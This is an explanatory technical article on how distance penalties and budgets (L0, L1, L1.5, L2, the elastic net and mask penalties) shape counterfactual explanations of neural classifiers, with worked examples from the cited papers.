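# Sparsity and regularisation in counterfactual explanations for neural classifiers

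## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes one sparse?

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. Comparing the two inputs shows what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The method suits neural networks, whose decisions depend on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on the input, without interpreting the weights.

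In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) started with a photograph that a network labelled "cougar" and searched for pixel changes that would make the network label it "cheetah". The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The search produces an altered photograph and a map of where it differs from the original. They ran it twice with the same photograph, network and target class, but with a different rule each time for measuring the size of the change. With one rule, the changes were mainly on the animal, while with the other they spread over the whole picture, including the background. Someone who saw only the second map might well conclude that the network classifies big cats partly by their surroundings.

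### The search

The standard method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were addressing a legal question about what a company could usefully tell a person rejected by an automated system without disclosing how the system works. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get it.

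To find such statements automatically, they turned the training of a network around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the prediction fits a chosen target. Boreiko and colleagues write the objective like this:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; L(k, f(x')) + \lambda \, d(x, x')$$

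Here x is the original input, x′ a candidate replacement, f the classifier and k the target class. L is the classification loss, often the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives k, so it is large when that probability is low. The function d measures the distance between the candidate and the original, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that distance counts relative to the loss. At λ = 0, distance doesn't count, so the best candidate can be any image the classifier confidently labels a cheetah, even one that shares nothing with the original photograph. If λ is very large, the best candidate is the original itself, and the decision does not change.

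Wachter and colleagues (2017) put λ on the prediction loss instead of the distance. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired output, and gradually raise λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Apart from the choice of loss, this is equivalent to the later version, because dividing by λ gives the distance a weight of 1/λ. But a large λ favours reaching the target in the 2017 version and staying close to x in the later one, which is easy to confuse when comparing papers.

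In one experiment, a small network predicted the first-year grades of law students from their race, earlier grade average and score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT). For a white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39.0, it predicted 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the average student. A search for a change that would bring the prediction to 0 lowered the LSAT score to 34.0 and left race and grade average unchanged, so the whole explanation fits in one sentence.

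Since λ has no direct interpretation, Boreiko and colleagues use a budget ε instead. They search all images within distance ε of the original for the one to which the network assigns the highest probability of the target class. With either a penalty or a budget, someone has to choose d and the value of λ or ε before the search starts.

### Edits and masks

d measures the size of the edit, δ = x′ − x, which is the new value minus the old one for every pixel or feature. Another family of methods penalises a mask, which marks where values are replaced but, unlike an edit, doesn't specify the new values.

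Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a mask that gives each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, while 0 replaces it with something uninformative, which can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. With a constant colour μ, the new pixel is m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ. The method searches for a mask that makes the score for the original class drop sharply, and penalises the total amount replaced to keep it as small as possible.

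A mask of this kind still answers a "what if" question, though it will not turn a cougar into a cheetah. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ask which parts of the image would most change the classifier's decision if it had not seen them. "If the head had been hidden" is a conditional of the same kind as "if your income had been £45,000".

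Every pixel in a classifier's input must have some value, so a region removed from a picture has to be filled with something. Strictly, one would average the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly have been there, given the rest of the picture. Chang and colleagues approximate this average with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, which fills the region to match its surroundings. Blur and noise are cruder ways to fill it, and they give the classifier images far from anything in its training data.

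Naming the feature to change can be less informative than giving its new value. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a classifier that picks an outing from the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on every hot day, and any other temperature would have changed that choice, so naming the temperature is enough to explain it. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. A hot day would have changed the choice to the beach, but a mild day would not have changed it, so naming the temperature explains very little unless the explanation also specifies "hot". Filling a mask with a blur raises a similar problem, because it tests only one of a great many possible replacements, and a different fill might have given a different answer.

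### Measuring an edit

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, uses the example of Alice, whose bank decides on her mortgage from four features: income, credit score, education and age. Changes to these features need a common scale before they can be added up, or changes in dollars will outweigh changes in years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose that two different edits, measured in these units, would each get Alice her mortgage. Edit A, (3, 4, 0, 0), raises her income by 3 and her credit score by 4. Edit B, (2, 2, 2, 2), raises all four features by 2.

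The usual measures of size belong to one family, the Lp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

L0 and L∞ are the two ends of the family, with definitions of their own.

| Measure | What it computes | Edit A: (3, 4, 0, 0) | Edit B: (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 8 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 5 | 4 |
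| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

Edit A is sparse and edit B is dense. A is the closer counterfactual under L0 and L1, but B is closer under L2 and L∞, even though the bank's classifier is the same in both rows. (L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling an edit doubles the other three measures without changing the number of features edited.) The power p need not be a whole number. In the cougar case, L2 gave the scattered changes and p = 1.5 gave the concentrated ones.

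Small and sparse are therefore separate properties, though papers often treat them as one. *GradCFA* (2026), which describes a method for tabular data, defines "proximity" as the average scaled change and "sparsity" as the share of features that change by at least a threshold set by the user. *FCx* (2026) counts every feature that differs at all. The count can therefore depend on a threshold, and it also depends on the unit counted, since recolouring a person's hair alters thousands of pixels, one region and one concept.

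### Valid, realistic, adversarial

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it on the counterfactual.

A counterfactual is realistic, or plausible, if it looks like data that the classifier would meet in use. This property is much harder to define precisely. One of the law school searches, run with a plain L2 distance, reached its target by setting a student's race to 0.3 in a dataset where race is either 0 or 1. The result was valid but unrealistic, since no student in the dataset could have that value. A realistic counterfactual may also be farther from the original input than the nearest valid one. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the shortest path across the decision boundary ends in a region without data, while a longer path stays among the data.

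An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, usually by a change that means nothing to a person. The objective above has no term to rule these out. Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap, describing one well-known attack, which finds the smallest change to an image that alters its class, as "a counterfactual by a different name". The overlap caused them little trouble with a handful of features, but it becomes the central technical problem with the many thousands of pixels in a photograph. This is why the cougar network was a robust classifier, one trained to keep its decision under small worst-case changes to the input.

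### Why ask for sparsity at all?

The main argument for sparse edits is that people understand them more easily. Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance partly because an explanation that alters only a few variables is "much easier to communicate and comprehend". Verma and colleagues repeat the argument that shorter explanations are easier to understand. For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that sparsity makes a counterfactual understandable, and they prefer a sparse edit to a small one when the two conflict. Their example is a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels across the image might flip the decision and would be the smaller edit, but they prefer a pronounced change to the mouth that leaves everything else the same.

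A second argument for sparsity is that Alice will find it easier to work on her income alone than to change many things at once. A paper from the following year with the same main title, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2021), states that a few changes are better than many, even if each of the few is larger. That is plausible for loans, although a few large changes may be harder to make than several small ones. Doubling an income, for example, may be harder than saving a slightly larger deposit and choosing a slightly cheaper house. The argument has little relevance to photographs, because the subject, such as the cougar, won't act on the explanation.

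Developers are the people who can act on an explanation of an image classifier, and they can use it to diagnose the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes comparing the counterfactual with the original to uncover features on which the model relies. Sparsity should help because, as Bender and colleagues point out, a counterfactual far from the original mixes the features that matter with ones that do not.

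These are all claims so far, and those about readers have had little testing. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only about 7% of counterfactual methods had their promised benefits tested with users. The claim about diagnosis needs a different kind of test, because an explanation can be short, clear and easy to act on but still describe the classifier poorly.

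A sparse counterfactual can leave out features it depends on, as a small example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows. A classifier reads three yes/no features and answers 1 if the third is on, or if the first and second are both on. Otherwise it answers 0. When only the first feature is on, it answers 0, and switching on either the second or the third changes the answer to 1. Each edit changes only one feature, so no valid edit could be sparser. Yet the classifier uses all three features, and switching on the second works only because the first is already on. The edit doesn't mention the first because it lists only the features that change. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore also report a set of features that must stay as they are.

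The law school network behaves the same way. Its predictions depend on race, but in the five-student example, the explanations for the three white students, including the one whose LSAT score dropped to 34.0, left race out. For the two black students, the closest counterfactual changed the LSAT score and also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but that the absence of such a change is not evidence that the decision was independent of race.

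No choice of d can make a one-feature edit valid if changing a single feature is never enough to flip the decision. But where several edits are valid, the penalty determines which one is chosen, and with thousands of pixels there are a great many valid edits. This raises the question of whether a sparse explanation is sparse because of the classifier or because of the penalty.

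## Why does one penalty change a few features and another change them all?

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see on a classifier so simple that nothing else could explain the difference. Close to the original input, a network's score for the target class behaves roughly like a straight line in each feature. The gradient w lists the slopes: wᵢ is how much the score rises per unit increase in feature i. An edit δ therefore raises the score by about w·δ, which is each slope times the corresponding change, added up. With a budget ε, the search becomes:

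$$\max_{\delta} \; w \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

### Slopes raised to a power

Each change should go in the direction that raises the score, so only the sizes remain to be found. The constraint is equivalent to keeping the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ below εᵖ. Take p above 1. Making |δᵢ| slightly larger adds |wᵢ| to the score per unit of change and uses up p|δᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹ of the allowance. At the best edit, the ratio of score gained to allowance used is the same number, μ, for every feature. If one feature had a higher ratio, shifting some of the allowance to it would raise the score further. Setting |wᵢ| equal to μ times p|δᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹ and solving for the change gives:

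$$|\delta_i| = \left( \frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu} \right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

The value of μ only scales the whole edit to fit the budget. The size of each feature's change is proportional to the size of its slope raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 that power is 1, so the edit is a scaled copy of the gradient. At p = 1.5 it is 2, so a feature with twice the slope changes four times as much. As p grows, the power falls towards 0 and the changes approach equal size.

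Take four features with slopes w = (4, 2, 1, 1) and a budget of 1:

| p | Power applied to the slopes | Best edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (see below) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1.5 | 2 | (0.91, 0.23, 0.06, 0.06) |
| 2 | 1 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) |
| ∞ | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Only p = 1 gives exact zeros. The formula fails there because the power would be 1/0, but under L1 every unit of change uses the same amount of budget whichever feature it goes to, so the whole budget should go to the feature with the steepest slope. For any p above 1, the first tiny change to a feature uses almost none of the budget, since p|δᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹ is zero when δᵢ is zero. It is therefore always worth slightly changing every feature with a nonzero slope. Moving p close to 1 makes these changes very small without removing them. At p = 1.1 the power is 10, and the second feature changes by 1/1,024 as much as the first, which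 is too little to see on a map of the differences but still adds to a count of changed features.

L1 has a weakness when slopes are equal. If the first two features both had a slope of 4, changing either one by 1 would raise the score by 4, and so would changing both by 0.5. The search's choice among these would depend on details such as its starting point. An explanation that mentioned only one of the features would therefore not show which mattered more to the classifier.

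The differences between the rows look modest with four features, but they become large in a photograph, where many pixels have weak slopes. Suppose an animal covers 1,000 pixels with a slope of 10 each and the background has 50,000 pixels with a slope of 1 each. At p = 2, each pixel changes in proportion to its slope, so the total change is proportional to 10 × 1,000 for the animal and 1 × 50,000 for the background, and 83% of the change falls on the background. At p = 1.5, each pixel changes in proportion to the square of its slope, and the background's share drops to 33%. The share is zero at p = 1 and 98% at p = ∞.

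This probably explains much of the difference between the scattered L2 edit and the concentrated L1.5 edit of the cougar. In the invented example, the L2 map correctly shows that the classifier responds to the background, though the response is weak and spread over many places. But someone who took the map to show where the classifier is most sensitive would wrongly choose the background, when each animal pixel counts ten times as much as each background pixel. The L1 map leaves out the response to the background altogether.

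### Limits on pixel values

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually written as 0 and 1, so an edit can't raise a pixel that is already at full brightness. Boreiko and colleagues prove that for p above 1 this alters the formula in only one way. If γᵢ is the room that value i has in the direction of its slope, then:

$$|\delta_i| = \min\left\{ \gamma_i, \; \left( \frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu} \right)^{1/(p-1)} \right\}$$

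A value that reaches its limit stays there, and μ falls until the other values use up the rest of the budget. If the four features above are pixels with a brightness of 0.4, each can rise by at most 0.6. With a budget of 1, the best L2 edit becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.37, 0.37) and the best L1.5 edit becomes (0.6, 0.57, 0.14, 0.14).

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) solves the L1 case for sparse adversarial attacks, which pose the same mathematical problem. The best edit pushes the value with the steepest slope all the way to 0 or 1, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out, so only the last value changed can stop short of an extreme. In the example this gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0).

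Colour images store separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and L1 treats them as three unrelated features. It can push the red value of a brown pixel to its maximum and leave green and blue unchanged, which produces a bright red dot. Boreiko and colleagues found single pixels with unnatural, extreme colours in their L1 counterfactuals, and they chose p = 1.5 as a compromise.

We can also use the pixel limits to estimate how many values an L1 step will change. On average, a value can move by about half the scale, so a budget of ε pushes about 2ε values to their limits. Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number for random images is slightly above 2ε for ordinary budgets. CIFAR-10 images are tiny photographs with 3,072 values each, and a common L1 budget for them is 12. One step would then change about 25 values, less than 1% of the image.

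Some earlier attacks solved the problem without the limits, then reduced any change that exceeded its limit to the maximum allowed. In the example, this turns the L1 edit (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0, 0, 0), which leaves 0.4 of the budget unused and raises the score by 2.4 instead of 3.2. The edit looks sparser only because the method ignored the limits when choosing which features to change.

A real network is not linear, so its gradient changes with the input, and the search has to recompute it while taking many small steps. Boreiko and colleagues use 75 steps from each of five random starts. For p = 1.5 they use a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which solves the linear problem at each step and moves the current image part of the way towards the solution. The usual algorithm for p = 1 and p = 2 needs to project an edit back inside the budget, and no efficient way to do this was available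 for p = 1.5.

The algorithm, rather than the norm, could therefore explain some of the difference between the L1.5 and L2 edits. Boreiko and colleagues ran both algorithms on 10,000 images with an L2 budget, and the algorithms reached similar probabilities for the target class. That makes the algorithm a less likely cause, although two edits can reach the same probability by changing different pixels.

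### How a penalty removes a change

With a penalty there is no fixed allowance. Each change has to improve the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose that one step of reducing the loss, with no penalty, would give the edit g = (4, 2, 1, 1). The penalised step looks for an edit that stays close to g but has a small penalty, and it can treat each feature separately:

$$\min_{\delta_i} \; \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_i - g_i)^2 + \text{penalty}(\delta_i)$$

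With a penalty weight of 1.5, four common penalties give these results:

| Penalty on each feature | What the step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0: 1.5 for any change at all | keeps changes above 1.73, removes the rest | (4, 2, 0, 0) |
| L1/2: 1.5 × square root of the change | removes changes below 1.97, shrinks the rest a little | (3.6, 1.4, 0, 0) |
| L1: 1.5 × size of the change | subtracts 1.5 from each change, stopping at zero | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
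| Squared L2: (1.5/2) × square of the change | divides each change by 2.5 | (1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4) |

The L0 rule is called hard thresholding. Keeping a change adds 1.5 to the objective, while removing it adds half its square. The rule therefore removes a change of 1, since removal adds only 0.5, and keeps a change of 2, since removal would add 2. The threshold is about 1.73, where half the square equals 1.5.

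The L1 rule is called soft thresholding. The penalty pushes the change towards zero with a constant force of 1.5, however small the change is. If the pull of the loss is weaker than that, the change stops at exactly zero. The push from a squared L2 penalty is proportional to the change, so it weakens as the change shrinks and never brings it to exactly zero. For the same reason, only p = 1 gave exact zeros with a budget.

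L0 and L1 remove the same two changes here, but L1 also shrinks the remaining ones, from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5. The smaller edit may no longer flip the decision. Suppose that g is also the gradient of the score, and that the score must rise by 18 to reach the target class. The L0 edit raises it by 20 and the L1 edit by only 11. Lowering the L1 weight to 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which raises the score by the required 18 but changes all four features. In a full search, later steps could enlarge the first two changes instead, so L1 doesn't always change more features than L0. But L1 does involve a trade-off between the size of the changes and their number, which L0 avoids.

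### Why ordinary gradient descent leaves residue

An L1 penalty produces exact zeros only if the search algorithm can reach them, and ordinary gradient descent usually can't. The penalty's slope is +1.5 when the change to a feature is positive and −1.5 when it is negative. Because the slope jumps between these values at zero, a step of fixed length tends to go past zero instead of landing on it.

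In the example, the third feature would change by 1 without a penalty, and its best change with the L1 penalty is zero. Starting at zero with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves it to 0.1, then to 0.04, −0.014, 0.237 and 0.164. The value keeps jumping back and forth across zero. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller, but the feature still counts as changed.

In each iteration, a proximal method first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, which here moves the feature from 0 to 0.1. It then applies soft thresholding, with a threshold equal to the step size times the penalty weight, 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Since 0.1 is below the threshold, the feature returns to exactly zero, and the same happens in every later iteration.

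Published results don't always make clear whether a feature stayed exactly the same or changed by an amount that rounds to zero. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent, and printed their law school results to one decimal place. A grade average that reads 3.1 before and after may have changed by a few hundredths. That does no harm in this case, because nobody would mention such a small change when explaining the result to a student. With thousands of pixels, though, the number of features counted as changed can depend mostly on the algorithm and on the threshold for counting a change.

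### Putting features on one scale

As a formula, Wachter and colleagues' L1 distance, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), is:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}, \qquad \text{MAD}_k = \text{median}_j \left( \left| X_{j,k} - \text{median}_l (X_{l,k}) \right| \right)$$

Here X is the dataset, with one row per person. A feature that varies widely in the population can then change a lot while the counterfactual still counts as close to the original. The MAD replaces the more usual standard deviation because a few extreme values affect it much less.

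They tried three distances on the law school network, asking each time what would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. The table gives the grade average and LSAT score in the counterfactuals for two of the students, both white in the original and in every result shown:

| Distance | First student (3.1, 39.0) | Fifth student (2.7, 18.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, unscaled | 1.5, 38.4 | 8.4, 20.6 |
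| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0, 34.0 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.1, 34.0 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the fifth student would need a grade average of 8.4, well outside any sensible range. One grade point affects the prediction much more than one LSAT point because grades span a much smaller range, so an unscaled search mostly changes the grade average. Scaling fixes this, and switching from L2 to L1 then removes the small remaining change in the grade average.

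The scale has a stronger influence under L1 than the table suggests. When each feature is measured in units of its MAD, its slope becomes wᵢ × MADᵢ, and L1 starts with the feature for which this product is largest. If the slopes are again (4, 2, 1, 1), and the second feature has a MAD of 3 while the others have a MAD of 1, the scaled slopes are (4, 6, 1, 1). The one-feature explanation then changes the second feature instead of the first. Different population data can therefore produce a different explanation even if the classifier stays the same.

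The formula also fails for yes/no features unless the two answers are equally common. When one answer is more common, more than half of the people have the median value, so the MAD is zero and can't be divided by. Such features need some other scale.

An L1 penalty does not always limit the change to one feature. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk from eight measurements, and looked for changes that would bring a woman's risk score to about 0.5. Changing insulin alone was enough for two of the three women they describe, but the third needed changes in both insulin and glucose. The straight-line model suggests two possible reasons. The slope for the first feature may have flattened as that feature changed, until the slope for the other was steeper. Or the first feature may have reached a limit, because the search kept every measurement within the range of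 the training data.

### Combining L1 with squared L2

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use both penalties at once, a combination known as the elastic net. Their method looks for a "pertinent negative", something absent from the input that would change the classification if it were present. For one handwritten 3, it finds a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. The search minimises:

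$$c \cdot f(x_0, \delta) + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma \, \|x_0 + \delta - \text{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term is large while the original class still has the highest score, and stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The second and third terms are the elastic net. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images, and penalises images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

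For a straight-line score, and leaving out the autoencoder, the best change to each feature is:

$$|\delta_i| = \tfrac{1}{2} \max\left( c\,|w_i| - \beta, \; 0 \right)$$

The L1 term determines which features change, because features with c|wᵢ| below β don't change at all. The squared term controls how far the others go, and settles ties by giving equal changes to features with equal slopes. The number of features that change depends on c and β as much as on the classifier. With slopes of (4, 2, 1, 1) and β = 1.5, setting c = 1 gives changes of (1.25, 0.25, 0, 0), while c = 2 gives (3.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0.25).

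Dhurandhar and colleagues solve the problem with FISTA, a proximal method that uses momentum from earlier steps to speed up the search. After each gradient step, it applies soft thresholding and then brings the values back within their limits. Of all the edits along the way that meet the classification condition, they keep the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty. Their formula uses β itself as the threshold, whereas the standard method multiplies β by the step size. This matters for anyone reusing their settings, because the same β removes more changes when the steps are shorter.

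### Replacing L1 with a count

L1 is popular partly because L0 is hard to optimise. Finding the best edit with a limited number of changes generally means comparing combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as features are added. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024) argue that a proximal method can work with L0 or L1/2 directly. Their objective combines the classification loss, the squared L2 distance, a measure of how typical the result is of the target class, and a sparsity penalty. The proximal step handles the sparsity penalty and the feature limits, which are the only parts without a usable gradient.

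Their method can also fix the number of changed features at m. After each gradient step it keeps the m most important changes and resets every other feature to its original value. With g = (4, 2, 1, 1) and m = 2, this gives (4, 2, 0, 0), the same as hard thresholding. Under some mild conditions, the method is guaranteed to approach a point that small adjustments don't improve, but this may not be the best possible edit.

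They compared the penalties on neural networks trained on house prices, wines and handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of features changed when a Gaussian mixture, a simple statistical model of each class, measures how typical the result is:

| Data | Features | Fixed count | L1/2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 12 | 2 | 3.09 | 5.76 |
| Wine | 13 | 2 | 5.73 | 6.98 |
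| MNIST digits | 784 | 25 | 77.4 | 115 |

The feature counts were set in advance, so they are not evidence that the method discovered sparse explanations, but the edits still worked. All 100 test cases for house prices and all 100 for wine reached the target class with only two changed features. On the digits, 99.1% of 1,000 cases succeeded with 25 changed pixels, compared with 99.3% for L1 with 115.

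On the wine data, L1 changed about seven features where two were enough to flip the decision. The extra changes did not make the counterfactuals more typical of the data. Sadiku and colleagues check this with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and one above 1.5 suggests an outlier. The wine counterfactuals scored 0.98 with two features changed and 1.01 with L1.

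This is good evidence that the length of an explanation can come from the method, though it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the norm. Sadiku and colleagues also searched for suitable penalty weights, so each column reflects both a norm and the weights chosen for it. Sparser edits were not always more typical. When they measured typicality by distance to nearby examples rather than with the Gaussian mixture, the digits scored 1.30 with 25 changes and 1.20 with about 81.

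Sadiku and colleagues also ran the elastic-net method on the house-price and wine data. It changed 2.99 and 5.14 features on average, fewer than their own L1 version, but reached a different class in only 94% and 92% of cases. Dhurandhar and colleagues had reported 100% on their own three datasets. The difference may come from the data or the settings, but it shows why a count of changed features means little without the success rate.

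### A penalty weight or a fixed budget?

In simple cases, a penalty and a budget are two ways of writing the same problem. The L1 penalty with weight 1.5 turned g = (4, 2, 1, 1) into (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0), an edit of L1 size 3. Projecting g onto an L1 budget of 3, which means finding the closest edit to g within that budget, gives the same answer. The projection is also soft thresholding, but with the threshold chosen to make the result fit the budget.

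A fixed penalty weight and a fixed budget behave differently across inputs. Suppose another input gives a g twice as large, (8, 4, 2, 2). A penalty weight of 1.5 now gives (6.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5), which changes four features, while a budget of 3 gives (3, 0, 0, 0), which changes only one. When the classifier responds more strongly, a fixed penalty weight lets the edit grow, whereas a fixed budget concentrates it on fewer features. The two methods would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which inputs have sparser explanations.

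Setting a penalty weight usually takes trial and error, because a good value depends on the scale of the loss and of the features. Wachter and colleagues automate this by gradually raising the weight for each input. Sadiku and colleagues try values between 0.001 and 1,000 for the weights on sparsity and typicality, and run a separate ten-step search for the weight on the classification loss. They also offer the option of fixing the number of features that change, because a penalty can't control that number precisely.

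A budget is easier to interpret, especially when it is a number of features. But it may be too small to reach the target class, and then the search finds no valid counterfactual. If it is too large, the search tends to use all of it even when a much smaller edit would have flipped the decision, because a larger edit can usually raise the probability of the target class a little more. Boreiko and colleagues found that their budgets worked for most images, but they recommend letting the user vary the budget and watch how the image changes, since some images need much larger edits than others.

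Budgets for different norms are also hard to compare. For ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues use 400 for L1, 50 for L1.5 and 12 for L2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the table shows two extreme ways of spending each budget on them:

| Norm and budget | Values it could move all the way from 0 to 1 | Change if spread evenly over all values, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
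| L1, 400 | 400 | 0.7 |
| L1.5, 50 | 354 | 4.5 |
| L2, 12 | 144 | 7.9 |

The L2 budget allows the fewest extreme changes and the largest change to the image as a whole. The contrast between sparse and dense edits therefore depends partly on the sizes of the budgets, as well as on p. A smaller L2 budget would have left a fainter trace on the background, but it would not have moved the edit onto the animal, because in the straight-line model the relative sizes of the L2 changes stay the same at any budget until some pixels reach their limits. The same choice between a weight and a fixed limit arises in methods that search for a mask, where the limit is on area.

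## What does a penalty on mask size do?

A penalty on mask size limits how much of the image the search may replace, whereas a penalty on an edit limits how far pixel values move. The mask penalty doesn't limit how much the replaced pixels change, so its effect also depends on what replaces them and on whether the search tries to change the classifier's decision or preserve it.

### Deletion and preservation

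Fong and Vedaldi set up two tasks. Deletion, the one described earlier, minimises the class score plus a penalty on the area removed:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here Φ(x; m) is the image after the replacement, and f_c is the probability that the classifier gives the original class c. Preservation looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high when the search replaces everything else:

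$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term is an L1 norm in both cases, because mask values never fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Of the three replacements (constant colour, noise and blur), they normally use blur. The blur has a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels, and mask values between 0 and 1 give a weaker blur. (The printed formula for blur runs the opposite way from the other two, with the strongest blur at m(u) = 1, so anyone reimplementing it has to reverse the mask.)

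In the straight-line model from the previous section, suppose the image is grey and removing pixel u changes its value from x(u) to a constant μ. This lowers the score by w(u)·(x(u) − μ) and adds λ to the L1 penalty. Deletion therefore removes every pixel for which w(u)·(x(u) − μ) is larger than λ, and keeps the rest. Removing half of a pixel halves both the score reduction and the penalty, so the best mask values are 0 or 1 unless the two are equal.

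Preservation selects the same pixels in this model, since keeping a pixel raises the score by the same amount that removing it would lower it. A real network is nonlinear, so the two tasks can select different pixels. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping one may be enough to preserve the label "dog", but both must be removed to eliminate the label.

The replacement colour matters even in the simplest case. Suppose that two pixels each have a slope of 1, that their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.5, and that λ is 0.3. Replacing the first pixel with a mid-grey of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.4, and replacing the second does nothing, so the mask marks only the first. Replacing them with black lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.5, so the mask marks both. The mask never marks a pixel that already has the replacement colour, however much the classifier depends on it.

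Anyone can check a mask by applying the replacement and running the classifier again. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred each object by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They attribute this to ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures containing more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. In a photograph of a truck, another explanation method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

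### Artefacts

A mask with one free value per pixel has 50,176 adjustable values for a 224 by 224 image. Fong and Vedaldi found that, with this much freedom, the search produced patterns instead of masks that hid objects. The mask for a photograph of a cup had fine swirls along the rim. The mask for a photograph of a tall pole didn't cover the pole but had sharp shapes in the sky. Both masks lowered the score as required, but the second is not evidence that the classifier had relied on the sky. Replacing some sky pixels with a constant colour while keeping their neighbours creates edges that were not in the original, and the classifier reacts to those edges. Blur reduces this problem because it doesn't produce sharp colour contrasts.

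The L1 term can't prevent these patterns, because it depends only on how much the mask removes. The penalty for removing 100 pixels is the same whether they form a square or are scattered across the sky. Total variation distinguishes the two cases by adding up the differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid 10 by 10 square has 40 places along its border where the mask jumps between 0 and 1, while 100 isolated pixels have 400.

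Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference between neighbouring mask values to a power β, which they usually set to 3. A single jump from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the penalty, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Their masks therefore tend to have soft edges, for the same reason that an Lp penalty with p above 1 spreads an edit over many pixels. With β = 1, the sharp and gradual edges would both add 1.

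They also make the mask coarse. The search adjusts a grid of 28 by 28 values, 784 in all, which they enlarge eight times and smooth. Finally, they shift the image by a few random pixels at each step while the mask stays in place. A fine pattern that only works in one exact position loses its effect, whereas a region that covers an object goes on covering it. The full objective is:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[ f_c(\Phi(x_\tau; m)) \right]$$

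Here ∇m(u) contains the differences between neighbouring mask values, and x_τ is the image shifted by τ. The last term is the average score over the random shifts.

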